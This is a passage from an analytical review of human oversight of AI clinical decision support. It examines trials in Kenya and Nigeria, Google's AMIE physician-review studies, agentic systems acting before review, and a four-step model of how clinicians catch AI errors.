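*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied the automatic version across 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics. Penda randomly gave half the officers at each clinic access to it. Nearly all the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, and OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, so both organisations had an interest in a good result. But the 108 physicians who rated a sample of 5,666 visits did not know which officers had the tool.

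The physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult. The reduction in treatment errors works out to about one fewer for every 14 visits.

The alerts had much less effect at first. The software also generated alerts for the officers without access but hid them, so Penda could compare how often each group finished a visit with an unresolved red alert. At the start, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so officers who saw the alerts were fixing hardly any more problems.

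Penda then sped up the software, appointed an enthusiastic colleague at each clinic to coach the others, and told each officer how her rate of unresolved alerts compared with her peers'. The unresolved rate fell to about 20% among officers with the tool and stayed near 40% among the rest. This supports the critics who want institutions to do more, because the same clinicians acted on more of the tool's warnings after managers made these changes.

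But the ranking also pressured officers to follow the AI's advice. An officer who rightly kept her plan after a red alert would have looked worse than a colleague who gave in. One officer complained that the tool flagged injections in red even after the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. A hospital that wants officers to feel free to reject bad advice should count only alerts that a reviewer has found correct.

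The colours were not reliable enough for officers to follow without question. The physicians found a treatment error in 68% of the visits that ended with a red alert for treatment and in 34% of those that ended with a green tick. Some of these errors were debatable, since two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained one, but an officer who took a green tick as proof that her treatment was right would still often have been wrong.

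Fewer errors did not clearly lead to healthier patients. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than four in ten patients answered. Patients' behaviour can also be a poor measure of care quality. Those who received unsuitable medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%, compared with 12.3% of those who received only suitable ones), perhaps because they were satisfied to go home with a drug.

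Penda staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, two of them about patients who died. One was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, for whom the AI issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and a check of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the officer saw the alerts, because they did not yet display reliably. The other was a young adult with chest pain. The AI generated warnings, but the software hid them because the officer did not have access to the tool. The reviewers thought both deaths might have been preventable. They found no report in which the AI's advice had created a new danger, but the reports cover only problems that someone suspected.

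### The randomised trial

The strongest test so far is a trial that Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. Between April and July 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients at Penda's 16 clinics. They randomly assigned the 103 clinical officers to work with or without the automatic version of AI Consult. They randomized officers rather than patients because an officer who switched between the two might have applied what she learned from the AI to patients in the comparison group.

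The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, or dying. Researchers phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians who did not know which group a patient was in decided whether the treatment had failed.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment could reverse the direction of the difference because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while another contributed 90 and 585. If failures were more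 common at clinics with many AI patients, the raw figures would make the tool look worse than it was.

The trial therefore showed neither that AI Consult prevents treatment failure nor that it has no effect. The researchers had planned for a drop from 20 failures per 1,000 patients to 10. Their best estimate was a drop of 5, with a range from 13 fewer failures to 1 more. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Alastair Denniston, another researcher on the trial, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many common illnesses get better with little treatment, so even much better reasoning may barely change outcomes.

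The tool did improve the officers' records. Physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of the notes were about 70% higher with AI. But AI made no clear difference in how often officers prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs correctly, or in how they managed high blood pressure. Some of the improvement may have been in the writing, since officers could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes.

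The physicians also examined 1,000 red alerts and the officers' responses, which provide some of the most direct evidence on clinicians' review in everyday care. They rated 918 of the alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians thought the officer's decision was justified in only 284 cases.

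Only 42 alerts were unsafe, so at least 674 of the 716 unjustified decisions were about advice the physicians considered neutral or better. This suggests that officers failed patients more often by neglecting sound warnings than by accepting dangerous ones. However, the physicians judged from records, and officers may sometimes have had good reasons they did not write down.

No safety problem emerged. Independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events, which included 6 deaths, to the tool. In the main analysis, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or went to hospital.

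The trial found no case of attributable harm among 4,693 patients, but it was too small to rule out rare harm. The true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,600. Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year, so that would mean roughly 250 serious injuries annually. The real figure may well be zero, but neither the trial nor the officers' presence can establish that.

### Physicians who examined the same patients

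Most of the Kenyan evidence on decision quality comes from physicians who read the notes afterwards and cannot know what the officer failed to ask or write down. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, avoided this problem at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria.

A community health worker with three years of training saw each of the 660 patients and wrote a plan. An LLM commented on the plan, and the worker could then revise it. A physician then examined the same patient independently and provided the treatment, so the LLM's advice never affected anyone's care. Later the physician compared the worker's two plans without being told which came after the LLM's comments. The researchers also arranged laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia.

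The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and in 95% of visits they believed that the LLM helped them provide better care. But the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans and about 63% of the revised ones. Missing medicines became 2.5 percentage points less common, but the workers ordered more tests that the physicians thought unlikely to be useful.

The laboratory results were also mixed. After reading the LLM's comments, workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, which saved money and time. They also added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, which found only one case of each. Treatment for the three conditions did not clearly improve.

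One patient's case shows how an intervention can make sensible advice worse. The LLM recommended starting malaria treatment only after a positive test. The worker removed the test from the plan but kept the drug. The patient did have malaria, so the drug was the right one.

Abaluck and colleagues then asked senior academic doctors to review the notes of 59 patients. The team had chosen these patients because the physicians who examined them saw serious harm in the first plan or a large difference between the first and revised plans. The academic doctors found errors 16 percentage points less often in the revised plans than in the first plans. The examining physicians saw a drop of only 4 points for the same patients, which could be due to chance.

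Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic doctors may have better understood the long-term risks, or the physicians may have known that some patients were unlikely to keep taking their tablets. Either way, good ratings from people who only read the notes, as in the Kenyan studies, may overstate how much patients benefit. For the same reason, the Kenyan panel may have been too harsh on officers who rejected red alerts.

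### What would have happened without the review

The controlled studies in Kenya and Nigeria compare clinicians who have AI advice with clinicians who don't. None of them included cases where the AI's advice was followed without a clinician's review, so they cannot separate the effect of the review from the effect of the advice.

For example, suppose treatment fails for 20 in 1,000 patients without AI and for 16 in 1,000 when clinicians review the AI's advice. If treatment would have failed for 25 had everyone followed the advice blindly, the review prevented 9 failures, but if it would have failed for only 12, the review caused 4. A trial with the usual two groups would find 20 and 16 in both situations. The earlier experiments with planted errors measure how wrong advice affects doctors, but only on written cases.

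In the Nigerian study, Abaluck and colleagues used another LLM, GPT-5, to sort the recommendations by whether they would bring the worker's plan closer to the physician's or take it further away, and recorded which ones the worker followed. Their averages allow a rough estimate of how the plans would have changed if the workers had followed every recommendation. In the table, the net gain is the number of recommendations that bring plans closer minus the number that take them further away, per 100 patients.

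| Kind of recommendation | Share followed when it brought the plan closer | Share followed when it took the plan further away | Net gain if workers had followed everything | Net gain after their review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% | 6 | 10 |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% | −12 | −4 |
| General advice | 34% | 11% | 21 | 10 |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% | 51 | 13 |

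For prescriptions and tests, the workers did slightly better by reviewing the recommendations than they would have by following them all. They were fairly selective about prescriptions, where a mistake can do the most direct harm. For general advice and suggestions about the history and examination, they would have come closer to the physician by following everything, because they ignored many useful suggestions. Across all the recommendations, their review cut the net gain from 66 to 30.

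These figures are weak evidence, because a missing question counts the same as a dangerous drug and the physician is presumed to be right. The workers had also learned to treat the LLM's comments as possibly flawed, and they knew that no patient would receive the plan. Still, the table suggests that review can be worthwhile for prescriptions even if it discards good advice elsewhere. An overall average would not show this difference.

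A better study could build on the Nigerian design by saving three plans for each patient: the clinician's own, the AI's complete plan, and the clinician's plan after reviewing the AI's. A physician who examined and treated the patient would then judge all three without knowing their source. This would show whether the clinician's review improved on the AI's plan, and it would not expose anyone to unreviewed advice. It could not measure what would have happened to the patient under each plan.

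Few researchers have run trials of any kind with real patients. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that 1,048 of the 4,609 clinical LLM studies in the review mentioned earlier used real patient data. Only 19 of those were prospective randomised trials, in which researchers assign people to groups at random and then follow what happens. That is about one in 240 of all the studies.

### When the AI acts before anyone looks

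AI Consult can only give advice, so nothing happens to the patient until the officer acts. An agentic system can order the test or send the message itself, so a clinician may review the action only after it has taken effect.

For *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 doctors and nurses in Germany about agentic AI. The interviewees expected less routine paperwork but more work supervising the AI and dealing with exceptions. They also expected to remain responsible for actions they had delegated to it. These are mostly predictions, and they do not show how well clinicians would supervise an agent in practice.

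An AI system might handle blood results for a family practice. A man's potassium is slightly low, so the system prescribes a supplement, sends him a message to collect it and cancels next week's blood test. His doctor checks the system's work that evening. She knows he has just started another drug that raises potassium, so the supplement could be dangerous.

Her knowledge would have been most useful before the message went out. The system could have prepared the prescription and held it until she approved it. Korom and colleagues suggest that future versions of their tool could work similarly, with an agent carrying out only the actions a clinician has confirmed.

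Penda found that even when an AI only gives advice, the advice can come too late. Its developers first considered running AI Consult when the officer sent the patient to the pharmacy or laboratory. But in testing, the officer had often explained the next steps to the patient by then and was uncomfortable taking them back. Some officers also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so Penda had to coach them to write during the consultation.

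A doctor who sees an action only after it has happened needs a complete record of what the system did. If her screen lists the new prescription but not the cancelled blood test, she would stop the supplement but leave the man without the test. She should also be able to see what information the system used, because one misread result can affect every later step. If a system gets each step right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, about 18% of ten-step tasks will contain at least one mistake.

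She also needs a way to undo each step. She can cancel the prescription until the pharmacist dispenses it, and she can rebook the blood test if an appointment is still available. She cannot unsend the message, so someone has to phone the man and make sure he understands the correction. If he has already taken the tablets, she can only monitor him and treat any harm. Utah's plan to let clinicians review prescription renewals after they go out has the same limit.

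Requiring a doctor to approve every step would use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. If the agent took ten steps for each of 20 patients a day and the doctor spent 30 seconds on each step, she would need an hour and 40 minutes a day. If she approved only the two steps per patient that were hardest to reverse, she would need 20 minutes. The hospital would have to decide in advance which steps those were. Drafting a referral is easy to reverse, but sending a prescription or cancelling an appointment may not be.

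Before letting an agent act on real patients, a hospital could test how quickly clinicians catch and undo its errors. It could give the agent fictional patients, plant an error partway through some tasks, and time how long clinicians take to notice it and reverse every step that followed. If they usually needed six hours and a pharmacy usually dispensed within two, reviewing prescriptions after the agent issued them would come too late for many patients.

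## Can all four conditions be met at once?

A hospital could do fairly well on each of the four conditions and still correct fewer than half of its AI system's errors. To correct an error, a doctor has to examine the recommendation, recognise that it is wrong, reject it, and do so early enough to change the patient's care. The error gets through if she fails at any of these steps.

### How losses at each step combine

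Suppose a system makes 100 wrong recommendations. The doctor examines 80 of them and approves the other 20 after a glance. She recognises 64 of the 80 as wrong. She rejects 51 of those 64 and lets the rest stand because her consultant favours them or the paperwork would take too long. Of her 51 rejections, 41 take effect in time. She succeeds about 80% of the time at each step but corrects only 41% of the errors.

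In general, the chance that she corrects an error is:

P(she examines it) × P(she recognises it, if she examines it) × P(she rejects it, if she recognises it) × P(the rejection takes effect, if she makes it)

If each condition were met 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would be met together about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The 80% is invented, and researchers don't yet seem to have measured all four conditions in the same clinic.

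Fixing one condition therefore helps less than a hospital might expect. If training made this doctor perfect at recognising errors, she would correct 51% of them instead of 41%. To correct 90%, she would have to succeed more than 97% of the time at every step. If she had time to examine only one recommendation in five, she could correct at most 20% of the errors, however much she knew.

The chance of success at each step applies only to the errors that reach it. A doctor cannot recognise an error in advice she never examined, and her freedom to reject advice makes no difference if she thinks the advice is right. For the same reason, a hospital cannot measure each step separately and multiply the averages. Suppose the doctor is rested on half her days and succeeds 95% of the time at every step, but is exhausted on the other half and succeeds 65% of the time. Her average at each step is 80%,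 and multiplying the four averages gives 41%. But she corrects about 81% of errors on good days and 18% on bad ones, which is about 50% overall. To get the right figure, the hospital would have to follow the same errors through all four steps.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point in its general framework for human oversight, where catching errors depends on whether they are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work.

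Another account of oversight, by Sterz and colleagues, includes motivation. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* that this account requires an overseer to have the power to intervene, enough knowledge, control over her own conduct (she must not be exhausted, for example) and the intention to do the job properly. Motivation isn't one of the four conditions used here, but a doctor who finds reviewing tedious might examine fewer recommendations, think less about each one and be slower to act.

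### When meeting one condition weakens another

Some measures that help with one condition make another harder to meet. The most obvious conflict is between knowledge and time. A full check takes about ten minutes on the earlier estimate, so a doctor with an hour for 20 recommendations could check six fully or spend three minutes on each of the 20. Suppose full checks reveal 90% of errors and three-minute checks reveal 40%. If she picked the six at random, she would find 27% of all errors, compared with 40% if she briefly checked all 20. If brief checks revealed only 20%, she would find more errors with six full checks.

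Checking everything briefly can also be demoralising. Faas and colleagues ran four workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for mistakes they thought the AI was likely to make, or to concentrate on borderline grades. A wrong grade is much less serious than a wrong treatment, but a doctor might well feel the same about a long queue of approvals. To check selectively, as the participants preferred, she would need to know where the system was weak.

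Explanations also take time to read. A doctor who reads about 250 words a minute would need 20 minutes a day to read 20 explanations of 250 words each. If she takes that time from reading patients' records, she may understand the system's argument better but know less about whether it fits the patient.

Greater freedom to reject advice can lead to more needless overrides. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the doctor succeeds 80% of the time at each of the four steps, so she corrects about 20 of them. If the hospital makes rejection easier and she now rejects 95% of the errors she recognises, she corrects about 24. But if she also rejects another 1% of the 950 sound recommendations, she makes nearly ten more needless overrides to correct four more errors. That could still be worthwhile if the errors are dangerous and the needless overrides are mostly harmless. The four-step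 formula leaves out needless overrides because it covers only wrong recommendations.

A quick approval screen has the opposite problem, because it lets the doctor act in time but also without thinking. If a one-click screen raised the share of rejections that take effect from 80% to 95%, but lowered the share of errors she recognises from 80% to 60%, she would correct 36% of errors instead of 41%. Hospitals could partly avoid this by letting her cancel an order with one click, but requiring her to look at the relevant test result before approving one that is hard to reverse.

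### Google's test of physician review

The most detailed attempt to design a system around physician review comes from Google. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi and colleagues adapted AMIE, a research system that interviews patients by text, into g-AMIE (for "guardrailed"), which required a physician to approve any individual advice before the patient received it.

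g-AMIE takes a history, forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks further questions to choose between them. A separate AI component checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain a diagnosis or a recommendation for that patient. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a structured clinical note and a draft message that gives the patient a diagnosis and next steps. A physician reads both alongside the full transcript, makes any edits she wants, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

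The researchers tested this with actors playing patients in 60 invented scenarios. Half involved conditions that physician assistants are expected to handle independently under British guidance, and the rest did not. Each actor played the same scenario three times, with g-AMIE, an early-career primary care physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Both groups of clinicians followed the same rule against giving advice as g-AMIE and wrote the same kinds of notes and messages.

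Twenty more experienced physicians then reviewed the cases without knowing who had conducted the interviews. Finally, 19 other physicians rated the results, and an automated grader compared the diagnoses with the right answers.

| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview contained no individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
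| Right leading diagnosis | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Raters judged the whole case favourably after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to the human groups. Physicians normally link their questions to a diagnosis and discuss it as they go, and nobody had trained these physicians to interview patients by text without giving advice. The study is more useful as evidence about the reviewers.

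Their edits improved g-AMIE's diagnosis in 4 of the 60 cases, made it worse in 13 and left its quality unchanged in 43. The raters approved of the reviewer's final decision in only half of g-AMIE's cases. In another 43.3%, they thought the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately, and in the remaining 6.7%, they thought there was too little information to send a message.

One explanation is that g-AMIE's diagnoses were already good, so the reviewers had less room to improve them and a greater chance of making them worse. But its leading diagnosis was wrong in about 11 cases, so some improvement was possible. The reviewers and raters may also have wanted different things. Reviewers often shortened g-AMIE's notes, for example by deleting its reasons for the list of possible diagnoses, and a rater could have marked the shorter version down. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that reviewers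 would do better with training and a more realistic setting.

The review did help in some ways. Reviewers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had invented or misreported, and they improved its follow-up recommendations. They also often added advice to seek more urgent care. But their edits generally made its test recommendations worse.

Google's design meets some of the four conditions much better than others.

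It does best on intervention effectiveness, at least in timing. The patient receives no diagnosis or plan until the physician approves it, so the physician never has to undo one. But the physician could only send the message or request a consultation. In later interviews, reviewers said they also wanted to phone the patient, order tests or call an ambulance. Because the patients were actors, the study could not show whether an edit would have improved anyone's health.

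Decisional authority was also strong. The reviewers could change every section, and the researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for the patient. They faced no pressure from managers, waiting patients or possible lawsuits, so a physician in an ordinary clinic might feel less free to make changes.

The results on time are mixed. Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken physicians in an earlier study. This compares two different studies, and typing is slow, so the saving over a spoken consultation could be much smaller. Reviewing g-AMIE's work took slightly longer than reviewing the human groups' work, probably because g-AMIE wrote longer notes. In interviews, seven reviewers described editing as mentally demanding.

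Epistemic capacity looks like the weakest condition. A reviewer could check the note against the transcript, but she could not see the patient or ask a question without arranging another consultation. That may matter a good deal, because a physician who only reads a transcript loses much of the advantage that experienced doctors had over Google's AI in a later simulation of 120 telemedicine visits with audio and video. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests* reports that the doctors were better at identifying critical warning signs and conducting physical examinations.

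Google therefore gave its reviewers real authority and enough time to intervene, but they still did not reliably improve the diagnosis. The study gives no figure for the four-step formula, because the researchers did not report what share of wrong recommendations the reviewers corrected.

### Follow-up with real patients

Google has since tested AMIE on real patients, but under a different arrangement. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) recruited patients with urgent care appointments at a primary care practice in Boston. One hundred patients completed a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before their appointment, and 98 of them then saw a doctor or nurse practitioner as planned.

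This time AMIE told patients about possible diagnoses before any clinician had approved them. A physician watched every conversation live through a shared screen and could stop it if she saw a risk of harm. She also spoke to the patient afterwards to correct any errors. The study therefore tested AMIE under constant supervision rather than the delayed approval used in the earlier simulation.

The supervisors never had to stop a conversation. According to the preprint, they commented on the content three times, including once when AMIE treated a past operation as upcoming. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports slightly different figures for the version published in *The Lancet*, with one hallucination and clinical clarifications in five cases. These results are encouraging, but the clinic had screened out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnancy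 and mental health problems. A study of 100 conversations could also easily miss a rare but serious error.

AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its top-ranked diagnosis was correct in 56%. Physicians who compared its management plans with the clinicians' own, blind to the source, found no clear difference in safety or appropriateness but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. AMIE's plans were used only for research, so no clinician had to accept or reject one.

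The study also shows that review can fail because the clinician has not read the AI's report. The researchers emailed AMIE's report to the clinician before the appointment, but in 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians completed (27%), they said they had not had a chance to read it. If a clinic relied on this review to correct errors, with clinicians reading the report 73% of the time and the other three steps each succeeding 80% of the time, it would correct about 37% of them.

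Another problem arose with the 26 patients who were due to see residents, who are doctors in training. An attending physician had to oversee each resident's final plan, but the researchers sent AMIE's report only to the resident because they could not predict which attending would be on duty. The doctor with the most authority over the plan therefore did not receive the report. Gaube and colleagues recommend spreading oversight across several people, which could help a hospital meet conditions that no single clinician can, but each person would then need the right information at the right time.

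Live supervision avoids some of these problems, but a physician has to attend the whole conversation, so it would save doctors little, if any, time. If a hospital removed the supervisor and relied on the later appointment, the clinician could correct AMIE's suggestions then, but the patient might already have worried about them or acted on them.

A larger trial may provide better evidence. In February 2026, Schaekermann and Chen's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announced that Google would work with Included Health, an American healthcare provider, to compare its AI with standard practice. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes the trial as ongoing, and results don't seem to be available yet. The comparison would show whether patients do better overall, but probably not how much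 the clinician's review contributes.

### Whether the conditions last

A hospital that meets all four conditions when it introduces a system may not meet them two years later. Most worryingly, clinicians may lose the skill they need to check the system.

The best-known evidence is the 2025 colonoscopy study that Ong and colleagues cited. Sánchez reports that endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards, a relative drop of about a fifth.

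The study compared two periods without a control group. Patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or the endoscopists may have been busier. Detection rates vary a lot between groups of patients. Without AI, the rate was 40.4% in one randomised trial that Sánchez describes and 20.3% in another. Sánchez classes the finding as a signal that needs testing. A stronger study would randomly assign endoscopists to use AI or not for several months, then test both groups without it.

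Even if the loss of skill is real, patients may be better off while the AI is working. In the same two trials, AI raised the detection rate by about 14 and 9 percentage points, more than the 6 points lost in the colonoscopy study. But oversight would still suffer, because a clinician who has lost skill would be less able to notice what the system missed.

There is very little evidence of this kind about LLMs. Of the nine main studies that Sánchez appraised, only the colonoscopy study examined whether clinicians retain their skills. The experiments with GPT-4 and similar models mostly lasted about an hour, far too short to measure a loss of skill.

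Reviewing AMIE's interviews instead of conducting her own could weaken or improve a physician's interviewing skills. She might gradually forget which questions to ask, and then fail to notice when AMIE leaves one out. But she would also read many thorough histories, and might learn from them. Researchers could find out by having physicians interview patients without AI before they start using such a system and again a year later, and comparing them with a similar group who never used it.

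The other conditions can also weaken. If a system saves each doctor an hour a day, a manager may fill that hour with appointments, leaving no time for checking. Rejecting advice may become harder to justify once most colleagues follow it. What clinicians learn about a system can also become outdated. Halfway through the Boston study, the researchers switched AMIE to a faster model because it was running slowly. They expected only a minimal loss of performance, but a doctor who had learned the first model's weaknesses could not assume that the second had the same ones.

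These changes can matter even if each is small. If each step in the formula fell from 80% to 75%, the doctor would correct 32% of errors instead of 41%. The hospital might not notice, because each measure would have fallen by only five percentage points.

### Four settings compared

The number of conditions a clinician can meet also depends on where she works. Researchers have not compared these settings directly, so the ratings in this table are judgements based on the evidence so far.

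| Setting | Knowledge | Time and attention | Freedom to reject | Effect on the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist with one complex case | Strong, except at the limits of the field | Usually enough | Strong | Usually in time |
| Busy general clinic | Broad, and often includes the patient's circumstances | Weak | Strong on paper, but slow to use | Often in time, if staff can reach the patient |
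| Emergency department | Strong on emergencies, weaker on the patient's history | Very weak | Depends on rank | Fast, but so is the harm |
| Clinic with no senior doctor | Weak on difficult cases | Often weak | Formal, with little support | Limited by drugs, tests and referrals |

The specialist comes closest to meeting all four conditions. An oncologist who spends an hour on a treatment plan can read the whole record, check the studies the system cites and discuss the case with colleagues. Few people can overrule her, and treatment often doesn't start for days. Her main difficulty is that such cases may have no clear right answer, so she could reject good advice or accept bad advice for sensible reasons. This arrangement also costs the most. It uses AI to improve her decision and does little to reduce her workload.

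In a busy general clinic, the doctor may know that a patient lives alone or never takes his tablets, but have only a minute to consider how this affects the recommendation. More training would not help much if she has no time to use it. The clinic would do better to limit the system to fewer recommendations, or to set aside time for reviewing them. Vedadi and colleagues describe one such arrangement at the French company Alan, which assigns each conversation with its medical chatbot, Mo, to a general practitioner. The doctor must rate every reply within 15 minutes and can edit replies or take over. Alan excludes high-risk conversations. The number of doctors limits how many patients such a service can take, and a patient could presumably act on bad advice before the doctor rates it.

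Fifteen minutes would often be too long in an emergency department. The patient is in the building, so a doctor can quickly stop a wrong treatment if she notices it, but she may have only moments to decide and know little of the patient's history. A hospital can do some of the checking in advance. For example, its pharmacists and senior doctors could agree on maximum doses and dangerous drug combinations, and have the software block any order that breaks these rules. The doctor would still have to judge anything the rules did not cover. The system would probably be safer if it commented on her plan, as in the Kenyan clinics, than if it proposed one for her to approve.

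A clinic with no senior doctor may benefit most from AI but be least able to oversee it. A health worker with nobody to ask will often miss errors that a doctor would catch, and harmful advice did reach the notes in Kenya. But she also makes many errors without AI, so a system that she oversees poorly could still improve care. To find out whether it does, a hospital has to assess the combined result of her work and the system's, not just her review.

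Such clinics can borrow expertise. Vedadi and colleagues describe ASHABot, an LLM chatbot on WhatsApp for community health workers in India, who receive only a few weeks of training. If the chatbot cannot answer a worker's question, it sends the question to nurse-midwives, who vote on an answer that the system can reuse. This gives the worker access to knowledge she lacks, though not necessarily in time for an urgent case. Like Utah's prescription renewals, it also depends on the system correctly identifying which cases to pass on.
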